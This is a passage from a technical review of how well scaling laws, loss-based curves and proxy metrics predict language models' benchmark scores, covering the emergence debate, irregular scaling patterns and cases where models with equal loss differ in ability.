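Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they merged their two steps into one formula, the average error rose above 30 points. But they had to fit the formula's seven constants to only 16 final checkpoints, because a single formula in N and D could not use checkpoints from partway through the runs. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted curve did not depend on model size. They were also predicting the scores of models with at least 80 times the compute of their largest small run. The two results are compatible, because a direct law seems to work well when it has few constants, a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, and a target not far beyond the small runs.

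The direct law is less accurate when the ratio of tokens to parameters varies. Krajewski and colleagues replaced its right-hand side with A/N^α + B/D^β, the additive law without an irreducible loss. The average relative error was 6.4 percent on held-out runs, which were those with the most compute or the most tokens per parameter. For written answers, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) builds on OpenAI's method and also finds that a formula in N and D fits GSM8K results more closely than one in compute alone. The paper predicts the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so a forecaster can choose a k that makes the score easier to extrapolate.

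A law that predicts task score from compute C alone gives the same prediction for any two models trained with the same compute, even if one has a higher loss because its ratio of parameters to training tokens is far from compute-optimal. A law based on loss partly avoids this problem.

### Predictors that use more than the average loss

A task score can also be predicted from many losses instead of a single average. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) put a weighted sum of losses from more than 200 validation sets into a sigmoid and fitted the weights separately for each of 14 tests. They used these curves to choose a data mix for a mixture-of-experts model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active for each token. The small models had at most 7 billion parameters, 150 million of them active. The chosen mix scored up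 to 3 percent higher than mixes from rival methods, and the search took half as much compute. This supports using such forecasts to rank data mixes, which is easier than predicting the large model's exact score.

Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict task scores, using 144 runs that covered six model sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and 24 training collections. Its average error was little more than half that of logistic curves fitted to loss. In an example with two of these model sizes, a logistic curve predicted too high a score for a 150-million-parameter model and too low a score for a 1-billion-parameter model.

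The network also gives 80 percent intervals for its forecasts. These contained the true score 77.6 percent of the time, so the stated uncertainty is about right. The network correctly identified the better of two training configurations in 76.6 percent of cases, compared with about 64 percent for the logistic curves. The tests included unfamiliar models such as OLMo-Hybrid-7B, a 2026 model that combines attention with recurrent layers and is much larger than anything in the network's training set. The network still predicted these models' scores better than the curves did. But it needs data from the first fifth of a run to predict the rest, so it cannot help a developer decide whether to start the run.

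*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each token of a worked solution by an expert, who can be a person or a stronger model. The paper calculates ten quantities from the model's next-token probabilities, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely, and averages each one in eight ways, for example with more weight on rare tokens. These 80 measures can show progress while the test score is still at chance, because a model that cannot yet solve a problem may still give a high probability to the right next step.

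They first used the measures to rank 18 reasoning models from six families on hard mathematics, science and programming tests. A combination of the measures, fitted on other tests, had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. They then used the checkpoints of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model up to step 80,000 to predict its scores on ten simpler tests at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute.

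The new measures gave the best prediction on five of the ten tests. On ARC-Easy, however, they were off by 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the loss curve, and on OpenBookQA they were off by 6.9 points, while the compute curve was almost exactly right. No single measure was best on every test, and the results come from one training run, so the experiment does not show whether the method can predict a larger model's scores from those of smaller ones.

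### The record so far

| Forecast | Compute of the target | Error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, HumanEval | At least 1,000 times the largest small run | Small for most groups, no figure given |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, ARC-Challenge | 3,800 times the largest small run | Slightly too low, no figure given |
| Gadre and colleagues, average of 17 tasks | 20 times all small runs together | 0.05 to 2.9% of the error rate |
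| Bhagia and colleagues, 8 tasks | 31 and 75 times all small runs together | 3.8 and 4.2 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues, 12 tasks | Up to 6.7 times the largest small run | 2.0 points |
| Hu and colleagues, 66 tasks | Up to 5 times the observed part of the same run | 2.0 points |
| Patel and colleagues, 10 tasks | 18 times the observed part of the same run | 2.4 points |

The forecasts that extrapolate furthest cover one test each and come without error figures. Those that report errors for many separate tasks mostly extrapolate less than 100 times beyond the small runs. Even an average error of 2 to 4 points can include a 10-point miss on a single task, as it did for ARC-Challenge.

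### Forecasting across model families

Because losses from different model families are hard to compare, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses scores on standard tests in place of loss. It takes the results of 77 base models from 21 families on tests such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, and looks for weighted combinations of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly a general ability score, accounts for nearly 80 percent of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasise reasoning and programming, brings this to about 97 percent.

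Their law then has two parts. Let S stand for a model's values on these combinations and E for its error rate on some more complex task:

ln(E/(1 − E)) ≈ β × S + α, and S ≈ θ × log C + ν.

The first part, a sigmoid in another form, has the same constants for all model families. The second part has its own θ and ν for each family, because some developers get more ability out of the same compute than others. Within most families, the general ability score rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, which explained more than 90 percent of the variation in the score.

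This arrangement lets a forecaster fit the first part to dozens of public models without training any or knowing how much compute the closed ones used. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, which require a model to take a series of actions. GPT-4 already existed, so this was a test on held-out data, not a forecast. Predicting a future model's performance also requires the second part of the law, and a new family's θ and ν are unknown until some of its models exist.

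Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask what score a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good post-training. For each test, they estimated the score that 98 percent of post-trained models stay below at each level of compute, and a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute described this boundary well. They used thousands of open models, including newly tested ones released up to March 2026. The boundaries for a pretraining budget of 10²⁴ operations are:

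| Test | Attainable score | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 83% | Some rise |
| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 56% | Stable |
| MATH, hardest level | 54% | Clear rise |
| MuSR, reasoning about long stories | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |

To check whether the boundary was stable over time, Zhang and colleagues divided leaderboard models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the boundary to each period and compared it with models from the next. If nothing had changed, 2 percent of the newer models would have exceeded the old boundary. On the four stable tests, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of that, or at most about 4 percent.

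This test is fairly easy, because most of the periods were only three months long and the comparison covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods. Averaged over the six tests, the error in the share of models below the boundary was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a boundary that ignored compute.

The rise in mathematics shows how such forecasts go out of date. Base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so better post-training can raise their scores only a little. But they score far below it on MATH and IFEval, where much of the final score depends on post-training. Better post-training methods can therefore raise scores on these two tests with no change in pretraining compute or loss, and a curve fitted to older models will then predict scores that are too low.

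## Why loss can fall while a task score does not rise

Under the equal-loss claim, one curve relates loss to task score for models of every size, but the score need not rise as the loss falls. On some tasks the score stays flat over a wide range of losses, and on a few it drops as the loss falls. This happens even among models with the same training text, tokenizer and architecture.

### Ranking the options

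The loss on a multiple-choice question depends only on the probability of the right answer. Accuracy depends on whether that probability is higher than every other option's. The next table shows three invented checkpoints of one model answering the same question:

| Checkpoint | Probability of right answer | Probability of strongest wrong answer | Loss on right answer | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
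| First | 0.10 | 0.12 | 2.30 | Wrong |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.61 | Wrong |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.90 | Right |

Between the first two checkpoints, the probability of the right answer doubles and the loss falls by 0.69, but the wrong answer is still more probable. Between the second and third, the loss rises by 0.29, but the model now gets the question right.

As training compute increases, models usually give more probability to wrong answers as well as the right one, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, which examines five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. A likely reason is that a better model gives more probability to any answer of the kind the question calls for. For any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. A model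 that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if the other 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, but incorrectly if it is all on one of them.

The paper also measures how much this reduces predictability. For each question in ARC-Challenge, it correlates several measures of a model's result with training compute. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions when the measure was the log-probability of the right answer, but for only 40 percent when it was the right answer's share of the probability given to all the options. Accuracy, which records only whether the right answer was the most probable option, followed compute even less closely.

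In an extreme case, *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) tested 435 small models on 2,000 MMLU questions with lettered options. The models' probabilities differed on every question, but their top-ranked letter never changed. Every model's accuracy was within five questions of 24.2 percent, so the scores reflected only a fixed preference among the letters.

The scoring rule can change which answer counts as the model's choice, even when the model stays the same. Suppose the right answer has two tokens and a total log-probability of −4, and a wrong answer has six tokens and a total of −6. The right answer has the higher total, but the wrong one has the higher average per token, −1 against −2. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a study of training models on other models' predictions, adjusts for length on HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, PIQA and OpenBookQA but not on its other 11 benchmarks.

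### Rising validation loss with rising scores

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that validation loss and task scores can rise together in real training runs. As a comparison for its diffusion models, the paper includes an ordinary next-token model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. This model eventually overfitted. It fitted peculiarities of its training text and its validation loss began to rise, but its multiple-choice scores kept improving. Loss rose on both right and wrong answers, but it rose faster on the wrong ones, so the gap between them kept widening.

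Ni and colleagues suggest that repetition makes a model overconfident about some stretches of text, which raises the loss sharply when the prediction is wrong. If the model gives one token in every hundred a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the average loss rises by 0.046. That is more than the calculated gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla, but it affects a test score only if those tokens help determine an answer.

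The effect also appears on programming tests. Ni and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code. Its validation loss started rising early, while its programming scores held up for longer. Too much repetition does eventually lower scores, as it did in a run with 192 passes over 500 million tokens.

When validation loss falls and then rises, it takes the same values twice. If the score improves throughout, two checkpoints of one run can have equal loss but different scores, an exception to the equal-loss claim. But Qin and colleagues found a single curve for runs with up to 64 passes over the same text. Their models had at most 600 million parameters, and larger models overfit more on a given amount of text, so perhaps few of their runs went far beyond the lowest loss.

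### Perplexity and accuracy in compressed models

Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, compared perplexity and accuracy in models damaged by compression. The study replaced the weight matrices of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with simpler approximations, which take less memory but make the predictions worse. It then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on six tasks:

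| Task | What the evaluator compares | Strength of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Full text of four options | 0.77 |
| PIQA | Full text of two options | 0.75 |
| ARC-Easy | Full text of four options | 0.68 |
| ARC-Challenge | Full text of four options | 0.62 |
| WinoGrande | Full text of two options | 0.45 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage | A single token | 0.20 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line fit accounts for. Perplexity therefore accounts for 59 percent of the variation in accuracy on HellaSwag and 4 percent on BoolQ.

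Xu gives three reasons for the differences between tasks. A score based on a full answer combines the probabilities of many tokens, much as perplexity does, while a BoolQ score depends on the probability of a single token. WinoGrande leaves out questions whose wording gave away the answer, so fluency alone helps less. On tasks such as HellaSwag, the right answer is usually the more natural continuation, whereas a wrong answer to a science question can be as fluent as the right one.

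Six tasks are too few to separate these reasons, and BoolQ is the only one with single-token scoring. Filtering cannot fully explain the WinoGrande result, because HellaSwag also uses wrong endings chosen to fool a classifier. The correlations may not apply to training. In Du and colleagues' training runs, WinoGrande scores followed loss almost perfectly, so compression seems to reduce fluency and task ability in different proportions than training increases them.

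### A proof that low perplexity can hide an error

In a long text, a single mistake can make the answer wrong while barely changing the loss averaged over all tokens. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a model that must copy a string of zeros and ones. Suppose the model correctly copies every prefix of some infinite string, always giving the right bit a probability clearly above one half. Then for every sufficiently long prefix, there is another string of the same length that the model copies incorrectly with almost the same loss. If the model is completely certain when copying the prefixes, its loss on the miscopied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

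The proof has three steps:

1. Take a long string that the model copies correctly and flip one bit. An earlier theorem shows that changing a small enough fraction of the input hardly changes the model's output probabilities.
2. The model therefore still outputs the original string, which is now wrong at the flipped bit.
3. The loss on that bit is large but finite, and the losses on the other bits barely change. Dividing by the length of the string makes the error's contribution as small as one likes.

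For example, suppose a model copies a 1,000-bit string and gives each correct bit a probability of 0.999. If one bit in the original string flips but the model's predictions stay the same, the new correct bit has a probability of only 0.001. The average loss rises from 0.001 to 0.008, a perplexity of 1.008, but the copy is wrong.

The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the usual kind, whose position embeddings meet a mathematical condition called compactness, as most in use do. The proof also assumes that the model always outputs the most probable bit and never gives any bit a probability of exactly zero. Veličković and colleagues checked the effect on a small transformer and on Google's Gemma 3 4B by comparing a string of zeros with the same string ending in a one. As the strings grew longer, the losses on the two moved closer together while the probability of copying the second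 correctly collapsed. Gemma's results were noisier because it sometimes predicted the end of the line too early.

The result guarantees that such strings exist, but not that they are common, and it does not show how long they have to be in practice. It also compares two inputs to one model, whereas a scaling law compares the average losses of different models on the same text, so it is weak evidence against using average loss to compare models. It is still a good reason not to treat low perplexity on one long document as proof that a model processed all of it correctly.

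A second argument in the paper applies even to a single token. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, is right a fraction a of the time, and always gives its choice a probability c. Its loss is

−a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c).

A model with 80 percent accuracy and a confidence of 0.70 has a loss of 0.53, while a model with 85 percent accuracy and a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 0.70 because each of its mistakes has a loss of 4.6. Choosing by loss would therefore select the less accurate model. At the same confidence, the second model would need an accuracy of about 89 percent to match the first model's loss.

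Researchers trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to tell whether each contained an odd number of ones, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, loss and score had a correlation of −0.94, so lower loss usually meant a higher score. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the checkpoint with the best score had one of the worst losses. Overconfidence is a larger problem when the test differs from the training data, because the model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right.

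### Thresholds and the dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By that definition, extrapolating from the smaller models' performance cannot predict an emergent ability.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens, the model gets each one right with the same probability, and only a perfect answer counts:

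| Probability of each token | Loss per token | Fully correct answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 1% | 3 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 8% | 2 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |

The model steadily gets fewer tokens wrong, but the share of its answers that are fully correct stays near zero and then rises steeply. A small test makes the early scores look even flatter, because a model that gets 0.3 percent of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about three times in four.

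Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model sizes. When they scored the same outputs by how many digits needed changing to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also added more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance.

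"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92 percent of published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench involved one of two measures, out of 39. These were multiple-choice accuracy and an exact match with the right answer. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models showed a jump in accuracy, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values (1 for the right answer and 0 for the others).

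Models still become useful fairly suddenly for someone who needs a sum to be entirely right, but a forecaster can predict the rise in accuracy by tracking the probability of each correct token.

Du and colleagues replied that their own models scored near chance on MMLU, GSM8K and the Chinese counterparts of both until the loss fell to about 2.2. The probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, both continuous measures, also showed a turning point on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart.

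The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but Du and colleagues point out that this need not reflect any knowledge of the answers. A model that always gives the letter B a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5 on four-option questions with evenly distributed answers. If it learns to give each letter a probability of 0.25, its score improves to 0.75, although it is still guessing. The models' scores went below 0.75 only after their loss fell below the threshold.

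Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This explains why the size at which an ability appears can vary. By the refitted scaling law, a model trained on 300 billion tokens needs about 2.8 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2, but one trained on 3 trillion tokens needs only about 1.3 billion. (These sizes are only an illustration, because the value 2.2 is specific to Du and colleagues' training text and tokenizer.)

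Du and colleagues' reply is strongest for the exam questions. They did not report continuous measures for GSM8K, where a model must get a whole chain of reasoning right, so exact-match scoring could still explain that threshold. Part of the MMLU threshold may also come from learning to answer with letters, a separate skill from knowing the subject. They attribute the threshold to difficulty instead, because RACE uses a similar multiple-choice format and its scores rose from the beginning.

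### What later experiments add

Errors that accumulate across steps explain at least some sudden jumps in task scores. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on problems with several steps. Final scores stayed near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, then rose sharply. A regression fitted to the weaker models accurately predicted the stronger models' accuracy on every step except the last. In one set of problems the last step was a simple division, so a sudden new ability to divide is an unlikely explanation. A model that gets each step of a six-step problem right half the time solves 1.6 percent of such problems, while a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time solves 53 percent.

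Some jumps in task performance remain under continuous measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The groups remained distinct under a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

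As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Suppose successful runs score 90 percent and failed runs score zero. If the share of successes goes from 40 to 60 percent, the average score rises from 36 to 54 percent, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 90. A researcher who trains one model per size, as most do, would probably see a sudden breakthrough. There was also a real threshold at a smaller size. No run succeeded with fewer than three layers, but some did with three or more.

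Zhao and colleagues found something similar on MMLU. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 80 different seeds, then trained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10 percent of the mix, some copies scored near zero because they did not produce valid answer letters, and the others scored 25 percent or more. The copies also fell into separate groups by loss on the MMLU answers, but not by ordinary training loss. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the same mix, every copy scored about as well as guessing or better. Resetting layers only imitates independent training runs, so it is uncertain how often large models trained from scratch would split this way.

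*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time. These are not task scores, but they suggest that a model can change suddenly even when the scoring method isn't the cause.

Scoring creates many, but not all, of the jumps in task performance, particularly when answers are long or tests are small.

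### Five irregular patterns

Sudden jumps are only one way for a task to depart from a smooth trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho went back to the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models and plotted each score against validation loss. As they report in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, improved predictably, meaning that the points lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. The other 28 followed five patterns:

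- Inverse scaling: the score falls as the loss falls.
- Nonmonotonic scaling: the score changes direction, for example by falling and then rising.
- Noisy scaling: the score improves overall, but the points scatter widely.
- Trendless scaling: the score has no visible relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough scaling: the score stays flat and then rises steeply, so a sigmoid fits better than a line.

Inverse scaling can occur when the correct answer on a test would be unlikely in ordinary text. If a model is told to end a famous proverb with an unusual word, one that has learned the proverb better may be more likely to give the usual ending. Average accuracy can also fall because fewer runs succeed. This happened over some range of model sizes in a counting task that Zhao and colleagues studied, even though average accuracy among the successful runs did not fall.

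The pattern for a task can change from one study to another. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of DataDecide (2025), a public set of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They measured the loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints, with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same C4 validation text. Three of the ten tasks that the two studies shared behaved quite differently:

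| Task | Gadre and colleagues | DataDecide |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Improves | Improves, with a different shape and amount of noise |
| CommonsenseQA | Nonmonotonic | Improves smoothly |
| BoolQ | Improves | No visible trend |

The two studies used different architectures, prompts and evaluation software, and Gadre and colleagues' version of CommonsenseQA had fewer answer options. BoolQ showed no trend in DataDecide because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Mistakes in the evaluation can matter too. The software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their tests had an incorrect answer key for Social IQa, so Lourie, Hu and Cho left that task out of their analysis.

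### How much better measurement helps

The 39 percent figure depends partly on what counts as predictable. Tasks with a breakthrough pattern count as unpredictable, although forecasters such as Meta and Bhagia et al. routinely fit sigmoids to task scores. But fitting a sigmoid doesn't help when all the small models still score at chance.

Testing models over a wider range of losses would fix cases like BoolQ. More test questions and training runs would reduce the noise and show whether an apparent decline is real. Krajewski and colleagues found smooth trends in accuracy itself on twelve tests, but they kept the training recipe and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. Most comparisons are less controlled, so their result is compatible with the failures elsewhere.

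Continuous measures help with some predictions. Patel and colleagues cite DataDecide's finding that measures based on likelihood, using 0.01 percent of the target model's compute, correctly predicted which of two training datasets would give better results more than 80 percent of the time on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests. Choosing the better dataset is easier than forecasting a score. Accuracy still depends on how the model rates the wrong answers relative to the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, the relationship with compute was lost once the calculation included the wrong options, and replacing each question's accuracy with a Brier score did not recover it.

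Averaging over many questions does not remove that problem either. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on every question, its test score can be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, depending on how the remaining 0.6 is divided among the wrong options on each question. Adding questions makes the measured score more precise but no easier to calculate from the probability of the right answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* proposes predicting the probability of each wrong option separately for every question, but leaves open whether those predictions would be accurate enough, given how widely the probabilities vary.

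Averaging over tasks gives smoother curves, but Hu and colleagues note that performance on the individual tasks may be improving, levelling off or getting worse. Lourie and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review of the evidence that choosing measures carefully reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it. The earlier paper offers more hope for the long run. It describes task forecasts as unreliable "under current practice" and compares them to neural network training, which was also unreliable until researchers learned how to do it.

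## How models with equal loss come to differ

Researchers have found several cases of models with the same loss but different abilities, which could refute the equal-loss claim. In most of these cases, though, the models differ in a way the claim doesn't cover, such as their training algorithm, their architecture or changes made after pretraining.

### Artificial languages with a known minimum loss

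Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated their own training text, so they knew the true probability of every token and the lowest loss a model could reach. One kind came from a random grammar that builds each sentence as a tree, and the lowest possible loss on this text was 3.196. Another came from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each. The most realistic text came from OPT models restricted to 2,000 common tokens. Most of the models they trained were transformers that, like Google's BERT, filled in masked tokens using the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token.

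Once a model was close to the minimum loss, they tested how useful its internal representations were for another task. They usually did this by training a simple linear classifier on the representations, for example to identify a hidden symbol in the tree behind a sentence. Three changes made the classifier more accurate while the loss barely moved:

- Longer training: accuracy rose by a further 1.6 points on grammar text and 4.0 points on hidden Markov text after the loss had levelled off.
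- Larger models: accuracy rose by 6.9 points on grammar text, 4.5 on hidden Markov text and 2.0 on OPT text.
- Ordinary training: models did better than others trained with an extra objective meant to harm the task without changing the loss.

The table shows the third comparison, for two tasks on grammar text and a transformer with 235 million parameters:

| Representation given to the classifier | Loss | Task A | Task B |
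|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Transformer, with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The true token probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The last row, which stands for a perfect predictor, has the worst results. A transformer's representations evidently contain useful information that its predictions lack, and the loss measures only the predictions.

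This also limits what the experiment shows about the equal-loss claim. Two models at the minimum loss assign the same probabilities to text like their training text, so comparing the probabilities of possible answers would give them the same score on any question that resembled that text. The differences appear when someone trains a classifier on the models' representations or fine-tunes the models. Most of the evidence for the equal-loss claim comes from prompting base models without further training, so both findings can be right.

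### Flat and sharp minima

Many different settings of a model's parameters can give the same minimum loss. Small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss around a flat minimum but raise it steeply around a sharp one. Liu and colleagues measured flatness with the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's curvature along every parameter. Adding independent random noise with variance s² to each parameter raises the loss on average by about s²/2 times the trace.

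They argue that ordinary training moves a model towards flatter minima:

1. Even a perfect model has a loss above zero, so each new batch still pushes the parameters in a somewhat random direction.
2. At a minimum, the variance of these pushes in any direction equals the curvature in that direction, so the parameters move around more where the minimum is sharp.
3. The combined effect is a slow drift along the set of minima towards a smaller trace. Liu and colleagues prove this for stochastic gradient descent with a small, constant learning rate.

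This could also explain why size helps. Copying a small model's weights into a larger architecture can preserve its outputs and most of its curvature, so the larger architecture contains the small model's minima along with others that may be flatter. On grammar text, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as the models grew, while accuracy on one task rose from 40.4 to 50.5 percent. The harmful objective instead raised the trace from 8.0 to 19.3 and lowered accuracy on a third task from 55.7 to 50.2 percent.

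These are correlations, and flatness may not be the cause. Liu and colleagues proved a direct link only for a one-layer transformer that fills in missing brackets. Its flattest solution compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, a method that also works on new strings. Sharper solutions can fit the training strings with random features.

Real language models are also much further from their minimum loss. The ordinary transformer in the table was within 0.008 of it, whereas Chinchilla's calculated loss is about 0.16 above the irreducible loss in the refitted law. By that law, getting within 0.008 would take roughly 400 trillion parameters and 4 quadrillion tokens, if the shortage of parameters and the shortage of tokens each accounted for half of the gap. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on real large-scale text cannot get this close to their minimum loss. Their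 experiment shows that loss does not fully determine a model's ability, but it does not show how much models with equal loss differ in practice.

### Total and active parameters in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains several subnetworks, called experts, in each of its expert layers. For every token, a small component called the router selects k of the E experts in a layer. Only the selected experts count towards the active parameters, which determine training compute, so adding experts enlarges the model with almost no extra compute. It also increases sparsity, the share of experts left unused, which is 1 − k/E.

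*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) trained mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, scientific writing and a little code. The models differed in width (512, 1,024 or 2,048), the number of experts per layer (8 to 256) and the number of experts active for each token (2 to 16). All the models had 16 layers.

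The next table shows what happens to models of width 1,024 with two active experts. Its values are calculated from the architecture, counting only the experts' parameters and assuming that the router uses all experts equally often.

| Experts per layer | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens handled by each expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 billion | 0.8 billion | 155 | 31 billion |
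| 64 | 0.2 billion | 6.4 billion | 19 | 3.9 billion |
| 256 | 0.2 billion | 25.8 billion | 5 | 1.0 billion |

Adding experts steadily lowered both training and validation loss. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, task loss also fell and accuracy rose. On the math benchmark GSM8K and its harder variant, GSM-Plus, task loss fell at first but then rose while pretraining loss was still falling. Accuracy on GSM8K rose and then declined.

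At the same pretraining loss, models with more active experts were better at mathematics, while scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag hardly depended on sparsity. Models with more active parameters also reached a lower minimum task loss on mathematics, and reached it at a lower pretraining loss. Loss alone therefore cannot predict mathematical ability across models with different sparsity, which contradicts the equal-loss claim. A single U-shaped curve would not contradict the claim, because the function that links loss to score can change direction.

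### The best number of tokens per total parameter

Nakamura and colleagues also plotted the scores against tokens per total parameter. TriviaQA and HellaSwag scores kept improving as this ratio fell, so more parameters helped even with the same amount of text. Mathematics scores peaked at around 20 tokens per total parameter. At any ratio, models with more active experts did better at mathematics.

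Here the number of tokens was fixed and adding experts took almost no extra compute, so this ratio of 20 marks the point beyond which more experts made the models worse at mathematics. Chinchilla's 20 is a different quantity, the ratio that minimises loss for a fixed amount of compute.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reasoning may need more computation per token, which more active experts provide. It may also need enough training text per parameter, which adding experts reduces. Extra experts would still help with factual recall because they add room to store facts.

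They then tested whether further work on the models could repair the loss of mathematical ability:

- They applied reinforcement learning with GSM8K's training problems. Scores rose, but the decline at high total parameter counts remained. Training on a different set of mathematics problems gave the same pattern.
- They generated 128 answers to each problem and took the most common one. This also raised scores without removing the decline. With still more answers, the decline gradually shrank for models with eight active experts but grew for models with two.

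For the first result, the evidence that the problem exists is stronger than the evidence that reinforcement learning cannot repair it. The pretraining text included GSM8K's training problems and synthetic problems derived from them. When the researchers removed this material and trained again, the pattern before reinforcement learning stayed the same, but some of the trends seen afterward changed.

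The pattern also appeared in models trained mostly on Python code. Adding sparsity helped when few parameters were active, but denser models scored higher on two programming tests when many were. Nakamura and colleagues caution that more training text could make sparser models the better choice even for reasoning, since each expert would then handle more tokens.

The mixture-of-experts results contradict the equal-loss claim if that claim is meant to hold regardless of sparsity, but they don't contradict the narrower claim about dense models that differ only in N and D. A large dense model also does more computation per token than a small one with the same loss, yet Du and colleagues' dense models followed a single curve on GSM8K. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that architecture matters little also comes from dense models.

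In a smaller experiment, Nakamura and colleagues fixed the number of experts at 16, with two active, and varied the learning rate and the initial weights. These changes produced a gap between knowledge and reasoning similar to the one caused by sparsity. Training settings can therefore affect this gap even when the architecture is fixed, at least in sparse models.

### Reading comprehension, attention heads and depth

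Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2025) found in *Parameters vs FLOPs* that, for a fixed amount of training compute, sparser models had a lower loss if nothing limited their total size. On tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, the relation between loss and error was the same at every level of sparsity. But on reading comprehension, sparser models did worse at equal loss.

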